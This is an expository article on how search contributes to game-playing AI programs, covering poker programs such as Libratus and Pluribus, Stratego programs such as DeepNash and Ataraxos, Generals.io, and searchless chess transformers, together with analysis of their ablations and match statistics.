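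In Coin Toss, for example, suppose that player 2's blueprint lets player 1 earn $0 by playing a coin that landed heads and $0.50 by playing one that landed tails. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would play only when the coin landed tails, and would then earn $1 instead of $0.50. To keep player 1 from earning more than the blueprint allows, player 2 has to guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time. This stops player 2 from always guessing heads, but it also rules out the best strategy, which is to guess heads 25% of the time.

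Libratus reduces this problem by accounting for what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. Player 1 could have sold a heads coin for $0.50, so playing it for $0 was a mistake. Player 2 can therefore let the value of playing heads rise by up to $0.50 without making it better than selling. The permitted range becomes 25% to 75%, which includes the best strategy. In poker, the same correction lets Libratus guard less against hands that a sensible opponent would already have folded.

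Libratus estimates the opponent's values, whereas earlier safe methods used cautious upper limits. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, the exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to the subgames could achieve. Libratus uses unsafe solving once, when it first reaches the third betting round, because this often works well there and needs less preparation. All later searches in the hand use the safe method.

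If the opponent then bets an amount that the abstraction does not include, Libratus adds the bet to the subgame and solves it again. This is nested subgame solving. Earlier programs rounded the bet to the nearest size they knew, which is a serious weakness. Brown and Sandholm tested the alternatives in a small poker game by leaving out one of the three bet sizes that the opponent could use:

| Response to the missing bet size | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
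|---|---|
| Round it to a known size | 1,465 |
| Nested unsafe solving | 148 |
| Nested safe solving | 119 |

Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the first two rounds, where its blueprint contained many sizes. To reduce the resulting errors, each evening of the match it chose three first-round bet sizes that the humans had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight and added those that were ready by morning. The program used the humans' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, without trying to predict their mistakes, and the responses it added were meant to work against any opponent.

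### How Pluribus plays with six players

Pluribus plays against five opponents, where an equilibrium strategy offers much less protection. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Every equilibrium spaces the players evenly, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player chooses a point from a different equilibrium, their combined positions are probably not an equilibrium. CFR is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. The practical goal for Pluribus was therefore to beat strong humans consistently.

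Each additional player greatly increases the size of a subgame, so Pluribus often cannot search to the end of the hand as Libratus does. It has to stop early and estimate the value of each position it reaches. The problem, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, is that a single value for each position would assume that the opponents play in a fixed way from there on.

To avoid this, Pluribus gives every remaining player a choice of four strategies for the rest of the hand:

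- the blueprint itself
- the blueprint with a bias towards folding
- the blueprint with a bias towards calling
- the blueprint with a bias towards raising

To create a biased version of the blueprint, Pluribus multiplies the probability of the favoured action by 5, then rescales all the probabilities. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. Players in the search choose among four strategies, the blueprint and versions biased towards folding, calling and raising, without seeing each other's choices. Pluribus estimates the results by playing out the hand, and CFR treats the choice of strategy like any other action. If Pluribus considers an unbalanced strategy, such as betting only with strong hands, an opponent in the search can respond with the version that folds more.

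Before it acts, Pluribus computes a strategy for every hand it could hold, then looks up the action for its actual cards. It also tracks the probability that each player holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After a round of betting, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Listing every possible hand is manageable in poker, but the equivalent list is not in games with far more hidden information, such as Stratego.

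To update the probabilities, Pluribus assumes that its opponents acted as it would have in their place. It therefore uses unsafe search, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) noted in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. They chose it because it tended to do better in practice than safe search and was about four times faster. To limit the risk, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for the possibility that opponents changed their strategy at any point in that round.

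The blueprint for Pluribus is much coarser than the one for Libratus, with only 200 buckets in each round after the first. It took 8 days to compute on a single 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 at cloud prices. Pluribus plays from the blueprint in most first-round situations and searches in every later round. During play it runs on two ordinary processors and averages 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself.

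### DeepStack and ReBeL

Other poker programs combined search with neural networks. DeepStack, which a separate team developed around the same time as Libratus, searches before every decision. In the first two betting rounds, it stops at a depth limit and uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand. The network's inputs include the probabilities of the hands each player might hold, because the value of a poker position depends on them. To train the network, the team had to solve a huge number of subgames with different probabilities.

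In an online trial, DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialize in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm pointed out that its developers never showed it was stronger than the best earlier programs, although it handled unfamiliar bets in the first two rounds better than Libratus did.

ReBeL, a later program by Brown, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Qucheng Gong, trains its network in a loop of search and self-play similar to AlphaZero's. Its network, like DeepStack's, evaluates the probabilities of all the hands rather than a single arrangement of cards. Poker programs moved from learned tables to learned networks but kept search.

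### The contests against professionals

Brown and Sandholm's group first challenged top professionals in 2015, with a program called Claudico. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 91 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand, according to Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs*. Libratus won its match in 2017, and Pluribus then played in two formats. One put a single copy at a table with five professionals, and the other put one professional at a table with five copies, which could not work together.

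| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 | Pluribus against five humans, 2019 | Five copies of Pluribus against one human, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Professionals | 4 | 4 | 13, five at a time | 2, one at a time |
| Program's result (mbb per hand) | −91 | +147 | +48 | +32 |
| Standard error | – | about 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Payments to the players | $120,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | up to $6,000 |

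The standard error for Libratus can be calculated from the p-value of 0.0002 that Brown and Sandholm reported. Luck alone would very rarely produce such a result, and Libratus also finished ahead of each professional individually. If Claudico's results varied as much from hand to hand as Libratus's, its standard error was about 50 mbb. Its loss would then be about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that the humans were better.

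Pluribus played far fewer hands than Libratus, so Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT to remove some of the luck. This method corrects for good and bad cards and accounts for how Pluribus would have played its other possible hands. It reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands give roughly as much information as 90,000 without it. Luck still matters a great deal. In the first format, the humans played 13 more hands than planned, and including those hands would have raised Pluribus's result from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb.

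The uncertainty is therefore large. For the table with five humans, a two-sided 95% interval for Pluribus's win rate runs from about −1 to +97 mbb per hand. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning and obtained a p-value of 0.028. In the other format, the p-value was 0.014 for the two professionals combined. Darren Elias lost 40 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 22. Chris Ferguson lost 25, with a standard error of 20, which is not statistically significant on its own. Results from both formats suggest that Pluribus was winning, but the evidence that it beats professionals is weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

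Pluribus also needed far less computing power than Libratus, mainly because it did not have to search to the end of every hand. Libratus used 100 processors during its match, and its blueprint took months to compute, while Pluribus used two processors when playing. Brown and Sandholm estimated that limiting search depth reduced the computation and memory needed for six-player poker by a factor of probably at least 100,000.

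### How much of this was due to search?

None of these contests measured how much search contributed, because the professionals never faced the same program without it. Brown and Sandholm explained that testing each of Pluribus's new techniques separately was not practical, because luck has such a large effect in no-limit poker and matches against humans are so expensive. Comparing Claudico with Libratus does not isolate the effect of search either. Libratus had a better search, but it also had a faster form of CFR, which allowed a larger blueprint, and it repaired its strategy during the match.

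Matches against a few professionals also can't measure exploitability. They show only that these players did not find weaknesses big enough to win in the time they had. Pluribus's steady results over the 10,000 hands against five humans suggest the same, but a better-informed opponent might still have found such weaknesses. AlphaZero-style Go programs had weaknesses that human players did not find for years, and the poker professionals had only days or weeks.

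A test against another program comes closer to an ablation. Before the 2017 match, Brown and Sandholm played several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own earlier program, which had won the main computer poker competition in 2016. The uncertainties here are 95% intervals:

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
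| Blueprint without its least likely actions | +18 ± 21 |
| Search, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | +59 ± 28 |
| Full search | +63 ± 28 |

Without search, Libratus was about as strong as its predecessor, Baby Tartanian8. Search improved its result by about 71 mbb per hand, with an uncertainty of roughly 32. This gain is large, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24. Most of the gain remained when Libratus avoided bets that Baby Tartanian8 would have to round, so it did not come mainly from confusing its opponent with unusual amounts.

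This test may still exaggerate how much a poker program needs search. Libratus never plays directly from its blueprint in the last two rounds, so its designers could make that part coarse. A blueprint meant to play alone might divide the same memory differently and play better, just as a network trained to play without search might do better than AlphaGo Zero's raw network. The improvement from −8 to +18 also suggests that Libratus's usual blueprint lost some strength to actions that CFR had not yet eliminated.

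### Twenty seconds and a factor of 100,000

Brown, who later joined OpenAI, has often used his poker work to argue that AI models should use more computation for each answer. VentureBeat reported that he told a TED AI conference in 2024 that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. His slides in *RL for LLMs* attribute a result about scaling in "a medium-sized poker game" to the 2017 work on subgame solving.

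Brown told the story in connection with Libratus, but the 2017 experiment used simplified games with only two or three rounds of betting and a few bet sizes. These games are small enough for a computer to find the best response to any strategy. Brown and Sandholm first computed blueprints with different numbers of card buckets in the last round and measured how exploitable each one was. They then replaced the blueprint's play in that round with the result of subgame solving and measured the exploitability again. The table compares the smallest and largest blueprints, with and without one of their strongest methods of subgame solving:

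| Game | Buckets | Exploitability of the blueprint (mbb per hand) | Exploitability with subgame solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small two-round game | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large two-round game | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large two-round game | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Three-round game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Three-round game | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small two-round game, search with 200 buckets did nearly as well as a blueprint with 30,000, so adding search helped nearly as much as making the blueprint 150 times larger. In the large two-round game, it helped about as much as making the blueprint 100 times larger. Both figures are within the range that Brown and Sandholm tested.

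In the three-round game, however, making the blueprint 100 times larger only halved its exploitability, while search cut it to a sixth. If exploitability kept halving with every further 100-fold increase, a blueprint would have to be about 180,000 times larger to match the smallest one with search. This is close to Brown's figure, which therefore looks like an extrapolation, since the largest blueprint tested was only 100 times the size of the smallest.

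The trend could not continue much further, either. A blueprint 180,000 times larger than the smallest would have 36 million buckets, but the last round of this game has only 55 million distinct combinations of cards. If each combination had its own bucket, no information would be lost by grouping hands, and enough training would bring the blueprint's exploitability close to zero. The blueprint must therefore improve faster than the trend predicts at some point, so the true factor is probably smaller.

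The experiment measured losses to a perfect opponent, not winnings against humans or other programs. The "model" was a table whose size was the number of groups into which it sorted the cards. The published comparison varies this number, not the training time, and does not compare it with 20 seconds of search. Subgame solving helped so much partly because it treated each hand separately, which removed the errors caused by grouping them. A neural network does not have to sort hands into fixed groups, so the factor could be very different for a program like ReBeL.

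## Stratego: search left out, then brought back

Libratus and Pluribus could search because a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. The board game Stratego hides far more information, and DeepMind left search out of DeepNash, its 2022 program for the game. Three years later, a university team built Ataraxos, which searches before every move and beat the most successful human player. The team also measured how well Ataraxos plays without search.

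### Too many arrangements to list

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a 10 by 10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. Each can see where the opponent's pieces are, but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

A set has eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners and smaller numbers of the other types, so the number of possible arrangements is

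40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

Subgame solving, the kind of search that poker programs use, computes a strategy for every hand a player might hold. In Stratego, the equivalent of a hand is the arrangement of a player's hidden pieces, and a program that handled a billion arrangements per second would need more than 10^16 years to go through them all once. Battles gradually reveal pieces, but the number of possible arrangements stays enormous for much of the game. DeepMind (2022) concluded that game tree search could not scale to Stratego.

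### DeepNash

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described how DeepNash learned both to arrange its pieces and to move them through self-play. In games with hidden information, self-play strategies can keep swinging back and forth, as they do in CFR. DeepNash's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), prevents this by changing the rewards. If a player chooses action a with probability π(a), and a reference policy chooses it with probability π_ref(a), the player's reward falls by

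η log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount. The constant η was 0.2 for DeepNash. If the reference policy chooses an action half the time and the player chooses it 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.2 × log(1.8) = 0.12. With this penalty, learning settles on a single pair of strategies. R-NaD makes those strategies the new reference and repeats the process. In theory, the sequence approaches a Nash equilibrium.

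DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, which put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

Although Perolat and colleagues described DeepNash as playing without search, it had a small hand-written check that looked two steps ahead. For each candidate move, the check assumed the most favourable hidden pieces and then the opponent's best reply from a limited set of safe moves. If the result was still clearly worse than the current position, the program dropped the move. The check affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon and did not significantly improve its results against a copy without it.

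Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, later questioned how strong the Gravon opponents were. Most serious players had already left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it. Sokota and colleagues aren't neutral, because they developed the rival program, Ataraxos, but the championship results support their doubts. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

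### How Ataraxos searches

Ataraxos has a setup network that arranges its pieces and a move network that provides a policy and a value. Both networks learn from self-play. The updates are large and the penalty on extreme policies is strong at first, and both decrease later in training. A belief network learns from the finished program's games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Given what a player can see, it generates plausible arrangements one piece at a time, so the program never has to list them all.

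Before each move, Ataraxos takes these steps:

1. It samples about 1,000 / n arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, where n is the number of legal moves. With 25 legal moves, it samples 40 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement and plays on until 40 moves have been made, with the move network choosing for both sides. Such a continuation is called a rollout. The network receives only the information that the player whose turn it is would have.
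3. For each legal move a, it averages the network's value estimates at the ends of the rollouts. This average is q(a).
4. It computes a new policy from these averages and draws its move at random from that policy.

The new policy π is the one that maximises

Σ q(a) π(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − β × KL(π, p)

where p is the move network's policy and ρ is a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. As in KLENT, the training method for board games, α preserves some randomness and β keeps the result close to the network's policy. The solution is

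π(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^α × p(a)^β]^(1/(α+β))

Ataraxos uses α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Here is an invented example with three moves that have equal probability under ρ:

| Move | Network's probability | Average from rollouts | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.10 | 42% |
| B | 30% | +0.12 | 55% |
| C | 10% | +0.08 | 3% |

A small difference in value makes B the most likely move, but A keeps a substantial probability, so the opponent still can't predict the choice.

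This calculation works like one more step of self-play training, but it applies only to the current decision and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The step can be larger than a training step because it doesn't affect the policy in other positions and its value estimates come from many more rollouts. Unlike AlphaZero's search, the calculation compares alternatives only for the first move, and the rest of each rollout follows the network's policy.

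### The match and the ablation

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four Stratego world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85%. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he could look for its weaknesses between games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program, according to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games.

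Ataraxos was also far cheaper to train than DeepNash:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 graphics processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues made both cost estimates. The length of DeepNash's training comes from the memory of one of its developers.

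Every game against Niemeijer used search, so the series does not show how much search contributed. The team measured that separately:

| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Search used in the match | 1.26 | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| 200 rollouts of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2,169 | 2,153–2,186 |
| Uniform belief instead of the belief network | 1.07 | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
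| No penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

Search added 123 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.67 against the same program without search, or about 0.62 to 0.73 across the interval for the version with search. These scores are approximate because Elo fits Stratego poorly. Good players choose many moves at random, which can make differences in strength look smaller.

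The version with a uniform belief guesses the hidden pieces as if the opponent had arranged and moved them at random. It gained 53 points rather than 123, so much of the benefit of search seems to come from guessing the opponent's pieces well, although the intervals for the two search versions overlap slightly.

Without the penalty for deviating from the network's policy, search made Ataraxos 362 points weaker than no search. The rollouts use the move network for both players, so an unrestricted search favours moves that exploit how this network plays but fail against other opponents.

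AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search results, but Ataraxos's move network chose its moves without search throughout training, and the team added search only afterwards. This ablation is therefore a fairer test of how well a network can play alone.

### Barrage, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player. The belief network was still training when the matches began, so the move network first played without search against three of the world's four top-ranked players. Niemeijer then played a second series, this time against the version with search:

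| Version | Opponent and world rank | Wins, losses and draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Axel Hangg, 4th | 29, 17, 4 | 0.62 |
| No search | Sébastien Crot, 3rd | 36, 12, 2 | 0.74 |
| No search | Pim Niemeijer, 1st | 26, 21, 3 | 0.55 |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer, 1st | 31, 14, 5 | 0.67 |

With search, the program scored 12 percentage points higher against Niemeijer, even though he had already learned something about its style. But the standard error of this difference is about 9 points, so 50 games per version are too few to rule out chance.

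The evidence from Hanabi is much stronger. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A perfect game scores 25 points. Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each condition:

| Players | Perfect games without search | Perfect games when everyone searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
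| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

The results improved each time another player used search. With five players, one searching player raised the share of perfect games to 39.2%.

Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two cooperating peasants. With search, Ataraxos beat its own network playing alone by an average of 0.107 points per deal (standard error 0.012). The network alone already beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by 0.152 points, and adding search raised the margin to 0.199.

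### What came from training and what from search

Better training probably accounts for most of the advance over DeepNash. An 85% score against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo. Subtracting the 123 points from search leaves about 180, or an expected score of 0.74 for the network alone. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 games and assumes that search helps as much against Niemeijer as it does in the ablation. But other results also point to better training, since DeepNash lost to Niemeijer in its demonstration and Ataraxos's Barrage network beat three top players without search.

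The new training method was also simpler in some ways. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared R-NaD and three other specialised methods with general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that lead to higher rewards. Over 7,000 training runs on five games, none of the specialised methods did better than the general ones. The games were much smaller than Stratego, so the team could calculate exploitability exactly. The team, which included several of Ataraxos's developers, suggested that earlier researchers had often tuned the general methods badly.

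Search added 123 Elo to Ataraxos, far less than the 2,130 it added to AlphaGo Zero, partly because Ataraxos's search can improve the policy by only one update. More rollouts make that update more accurate but don't allow a second. Sokota and colleagues suggested that methods from Obscuro might remove this limit. Obscuro, a program by Zhang and Sandholm (2026), uses a different search for hidden information and is superhuman at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

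### Training for longer during a game

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) tested another way to go beyond the single update. Before each move, their program continues training a copy of its network on games that start from the current situation. A belief model generates the hidden information for these games and trains along with the network. The program discards the changes after each full game because early experiments suggested that training for one situation could make the network worse in others.

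One version of the method includes Libratus's safeguard, in which an imaginary opponent can either enter the subgame or leave with a fixed payoff. A small temporary network learns the opponent's choice, so the program doesn't have to build the whole subgame. The safeguard is guaranteed to work only if training reaches an equilibrium and the payoffs are correct.

Another version relies on a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Kubicek and colleagues proved that if the original strategies have exploitability ε and the penalty has weight η, training on the whole game until it converges gives an exploitability of at most

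ε + R × √(4ε/η)

where R is the largest possible reward. With ε = 0.02, η = 0.2 and R = 1, the limit is 0.02 + √0.4 = 0.65, so even a nearly unbeatable strategy could in theory become much worse. The limit also does not cover a program that retrains separately in each subgame, where the total loss can be larger.

The practical results were better than this limit suggests. In small versions of Battleship, the bidding game Goofspiel and poker, extra training made weak strategies much less exploitable, but it sometimes made the strongest ones slightly worse. In larger versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, the programs had 10 or 30 seconds per move, and their opponents spent the same time on further training from the start of the game. All the longer methods beat a version of Ataraxos's single update, which gained little in Battleship. The best of them won over 80% of their Battleship games against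 a program without this training.

Kubicek and colleagues did not test their method in Stratego. Their starting networks were small and had trained for only 72 hours on one graphics processor, so they may have had more room for improvement than Ataraxos's network.

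## Programs that play without search, and what their networks compute

Ataraxos's network beat three top Barrage players without search, although its developers later added it. Other programs have beaten the best humans at large, complicated games without ever searching during play. Several chess networks play at master level by choosing moves directly.

### Real-time strategy games

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, both from 2019, are the best-known early programs that play without search. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, reached grandmaster level. OpenAI Five reached superhuman level in Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. In both programs a neural network chose actions directly, and the developers relied on elaborate training. AlphaStar trained in a league of programs, some of which practised only to exploit the weaknesses of others. OpenAI Five trained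 against its current and past versions and received hand-designed rewards during each game.

Much simpler training was enough for the online strategy game Generals.io, as Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) reported in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Two players command armies on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Every half second, both players move at the same time, and each can send half or nearly all of the units in one cell to a neighbouring cell. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. The first to capture the opponent's base wins.

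The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 15 million parameters. It started from random weights and trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned by playing against itself, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training used a policy gradient method of the general-purpose kind that Rudolph and colleagues had tested on small games.

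Training still relied on some hand-designed help. A random player almost never captures a distant base, so the first training games placed the bases only 2 to 6 cells apart, and later stages increased the distance. The agent played its public games with a running average of its weights over roughly the last thousand updates. After the earliest stage of training, this average was 65 Elo stronger than the newest weights.

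Straka and colleagues entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months, and it finished first in all ten weekly standings. The next table includes a few later games against the two strongest humans:

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans in rated games | 1,069 | 877 | 192 | 82.0% |
| Humans rated 100 or higher | 158 | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
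| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe, a hand-written program | 13 | 13 | 0 | 100% |

The result against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever, implies a lead of about 180 Elo. The series against shimatetsu is shorter, and an equal player would do at least as well about 3% of the time. Each turn, Human.exe checks about thirty kinds of plan in a fixed order and carries out the first that applies. It doesn't search a tree of moves and replies, so its losses provide little evidence about the value of search.

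### Why these programs did not search

Generals.io is difficult to search. A player with 60 cells has up to 60 × 8 = 480 possible moves. If the opponent has as many, a single turn has about 230,000 combinations, and self-play games last about 730 turns on average. Good decisions may also take many turns to show a benefit. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them. A search would have to look that far ahead or rely on a value estimate that already accounts for the benefit.

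Simultaneous moves and hidden armies add the same problems that make search harder in poker.

None of this proves that search would be useless. DeepNash's developers left search out of their Stratego program for similar reasons, but Ataraxos, a later Stratego program, gained from it. The time limit doesn't rule out search either, since a reduced version of Ataraxos's search added about 74 Elo while taking 0.26 seconds per move. Straka and colleagues did not test their agent with search, although Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, the poker program that searches before every decision.

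The agent is therefore good evidence that a program can beat the best humans at this game without search, but it does not settle whether search would make the agent stronger. The speed of the game also affects the comparison, because humans cannot calculate much in half a second.

### Learning chess from Stockfish's scores

Chess rewards calculation more than most games, so it is a demanding test for a network that plays alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the results of Stockfish's searches:

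1. They collected about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess.
2. Stockfish 16 searched every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would take a single processor 8,864 days.
3. The network received a position and a move, and learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges Stockfish's estimate fell into.
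4. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

The largest network has 270 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues compared it with several engines in a tournament:

| Player | Search during play | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
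| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer cannot have memorised its answers to the puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions appear in its training data. It nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but its rating in games was 171 points lower. It also rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, which implies that it would score about 9% against that version. Increasing the network's size 30-fold added 274 points, while 400 search simulations added 566 points to Leela's policy.

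How well a searchless network plays also depends on how closely the position resembles its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position with, for example, three white queens or two bishops of the same player on same-coloured squares. The network made legal moves in over 97% of such positions, so it had learned much of how the pieces move. But it chose Stockfish's top move in only about 30% of them, compared with 56% in ordinary positions. In an artificial test with up to 15 white knights, it chose the top move only 2% of the time.

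Mészáros and colleagues also tested their network in full games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The network played worse than deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, though it did better against Lichess users. An engine with search can apply the rules to any position, even one where its evaluation is less accurate.

### Why the same program rated 2,895 and 2,299

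On Lichess, the 270-million-parameter transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. If both numbers were on one scale, a player with the first rating would score about 97% against a player with the second. The tournament rating of 2,299 is not an independent confirmation of the lower figure, because Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament's scale to match the transformer's rating against programs. They suggested three explanations for the gap, but did not test them:

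- Humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the transformer sometimes fails to finish a won game.
- Humans and programs on Lichess seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.
- The transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than humans do.

Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, regardless of how many moves it took. The network's output therefore doesn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and the program may switch between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, when the network predicts a chance of winning above 99% for all of its top five moves, and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. Although described as searchless, the program thus relied on Stockfish's search to finish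 some of its games.

A comparison with Stockfish lends some support to the second explanation. The Stockfish version that produced the training data had a Lichess rating of 2,713 against programs, lower than the transformer's 2,895 against humans, yet it was clearly stronger in the tournament. So either ratings from games against humans run higher, or the transformer is unusually effective against humans. These possibilities are hard to separate because Stockfish did not play humans in this test.

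Ruoss and colleagues described the result against humans as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argued that "master" is a safer label. Online ratings tend to be higher than ratings from over-the-board tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in games with several hours of thinking time. Humans can calculate much further in such games than in fast ones, so a searchless network would probably do worse against them.

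### Policy play and value play

AlphaZero and Leela did better in the tournament when they chose moves by value than by policy. *Chessformer* reports the same comparison for Leela's 191-million-parameter network, on the same rating scale:

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value | 2,466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
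| Ruoss's largest transformer | 2,299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

Policy play runs the network once per move, while value play runs it once for each legal move. At the 20 legal moves per position assumed in the table, value play takes 20 times as much computation and gains about 92 Elo, or 21 Elo per doubling of computation. That is far less than the 120 per doubling that Braun measured for the first 100 simulations of a tree search. The networks differ, but part of the reason may be that value play uses the same amount of computation on every legal move, including obviously bad ones.

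Value play uses the rules to generate every possible next position and compares them, so by a strict definition it is a one-ply search, though researchers usually count it as searchless. Under that definition, only policy play avoids search.

### Training beyond imitation of search

Leela's policy learned to match the share of visits that a search gave each move, which is not quite the same task as playing without search. The training positions also come from games in which both sides searched, while a network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by training BT4, one of Leela's networks, on games it played against itself without search.

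For each move, they compared the network's value estimates before and after:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the expected score, between 0 and 1, of the player to move, and s′ is the position after the move, when it is the opponent's turn. If v(s) is 0.50 and v(s′) is 0.42, the player's expected score after the move is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. This is 0.08 better than expected, so training makes the move more likely.

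Without a further constraint, this kind of training quickly settles on a few moves and stops trying others. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the original policy π₀:

Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a))

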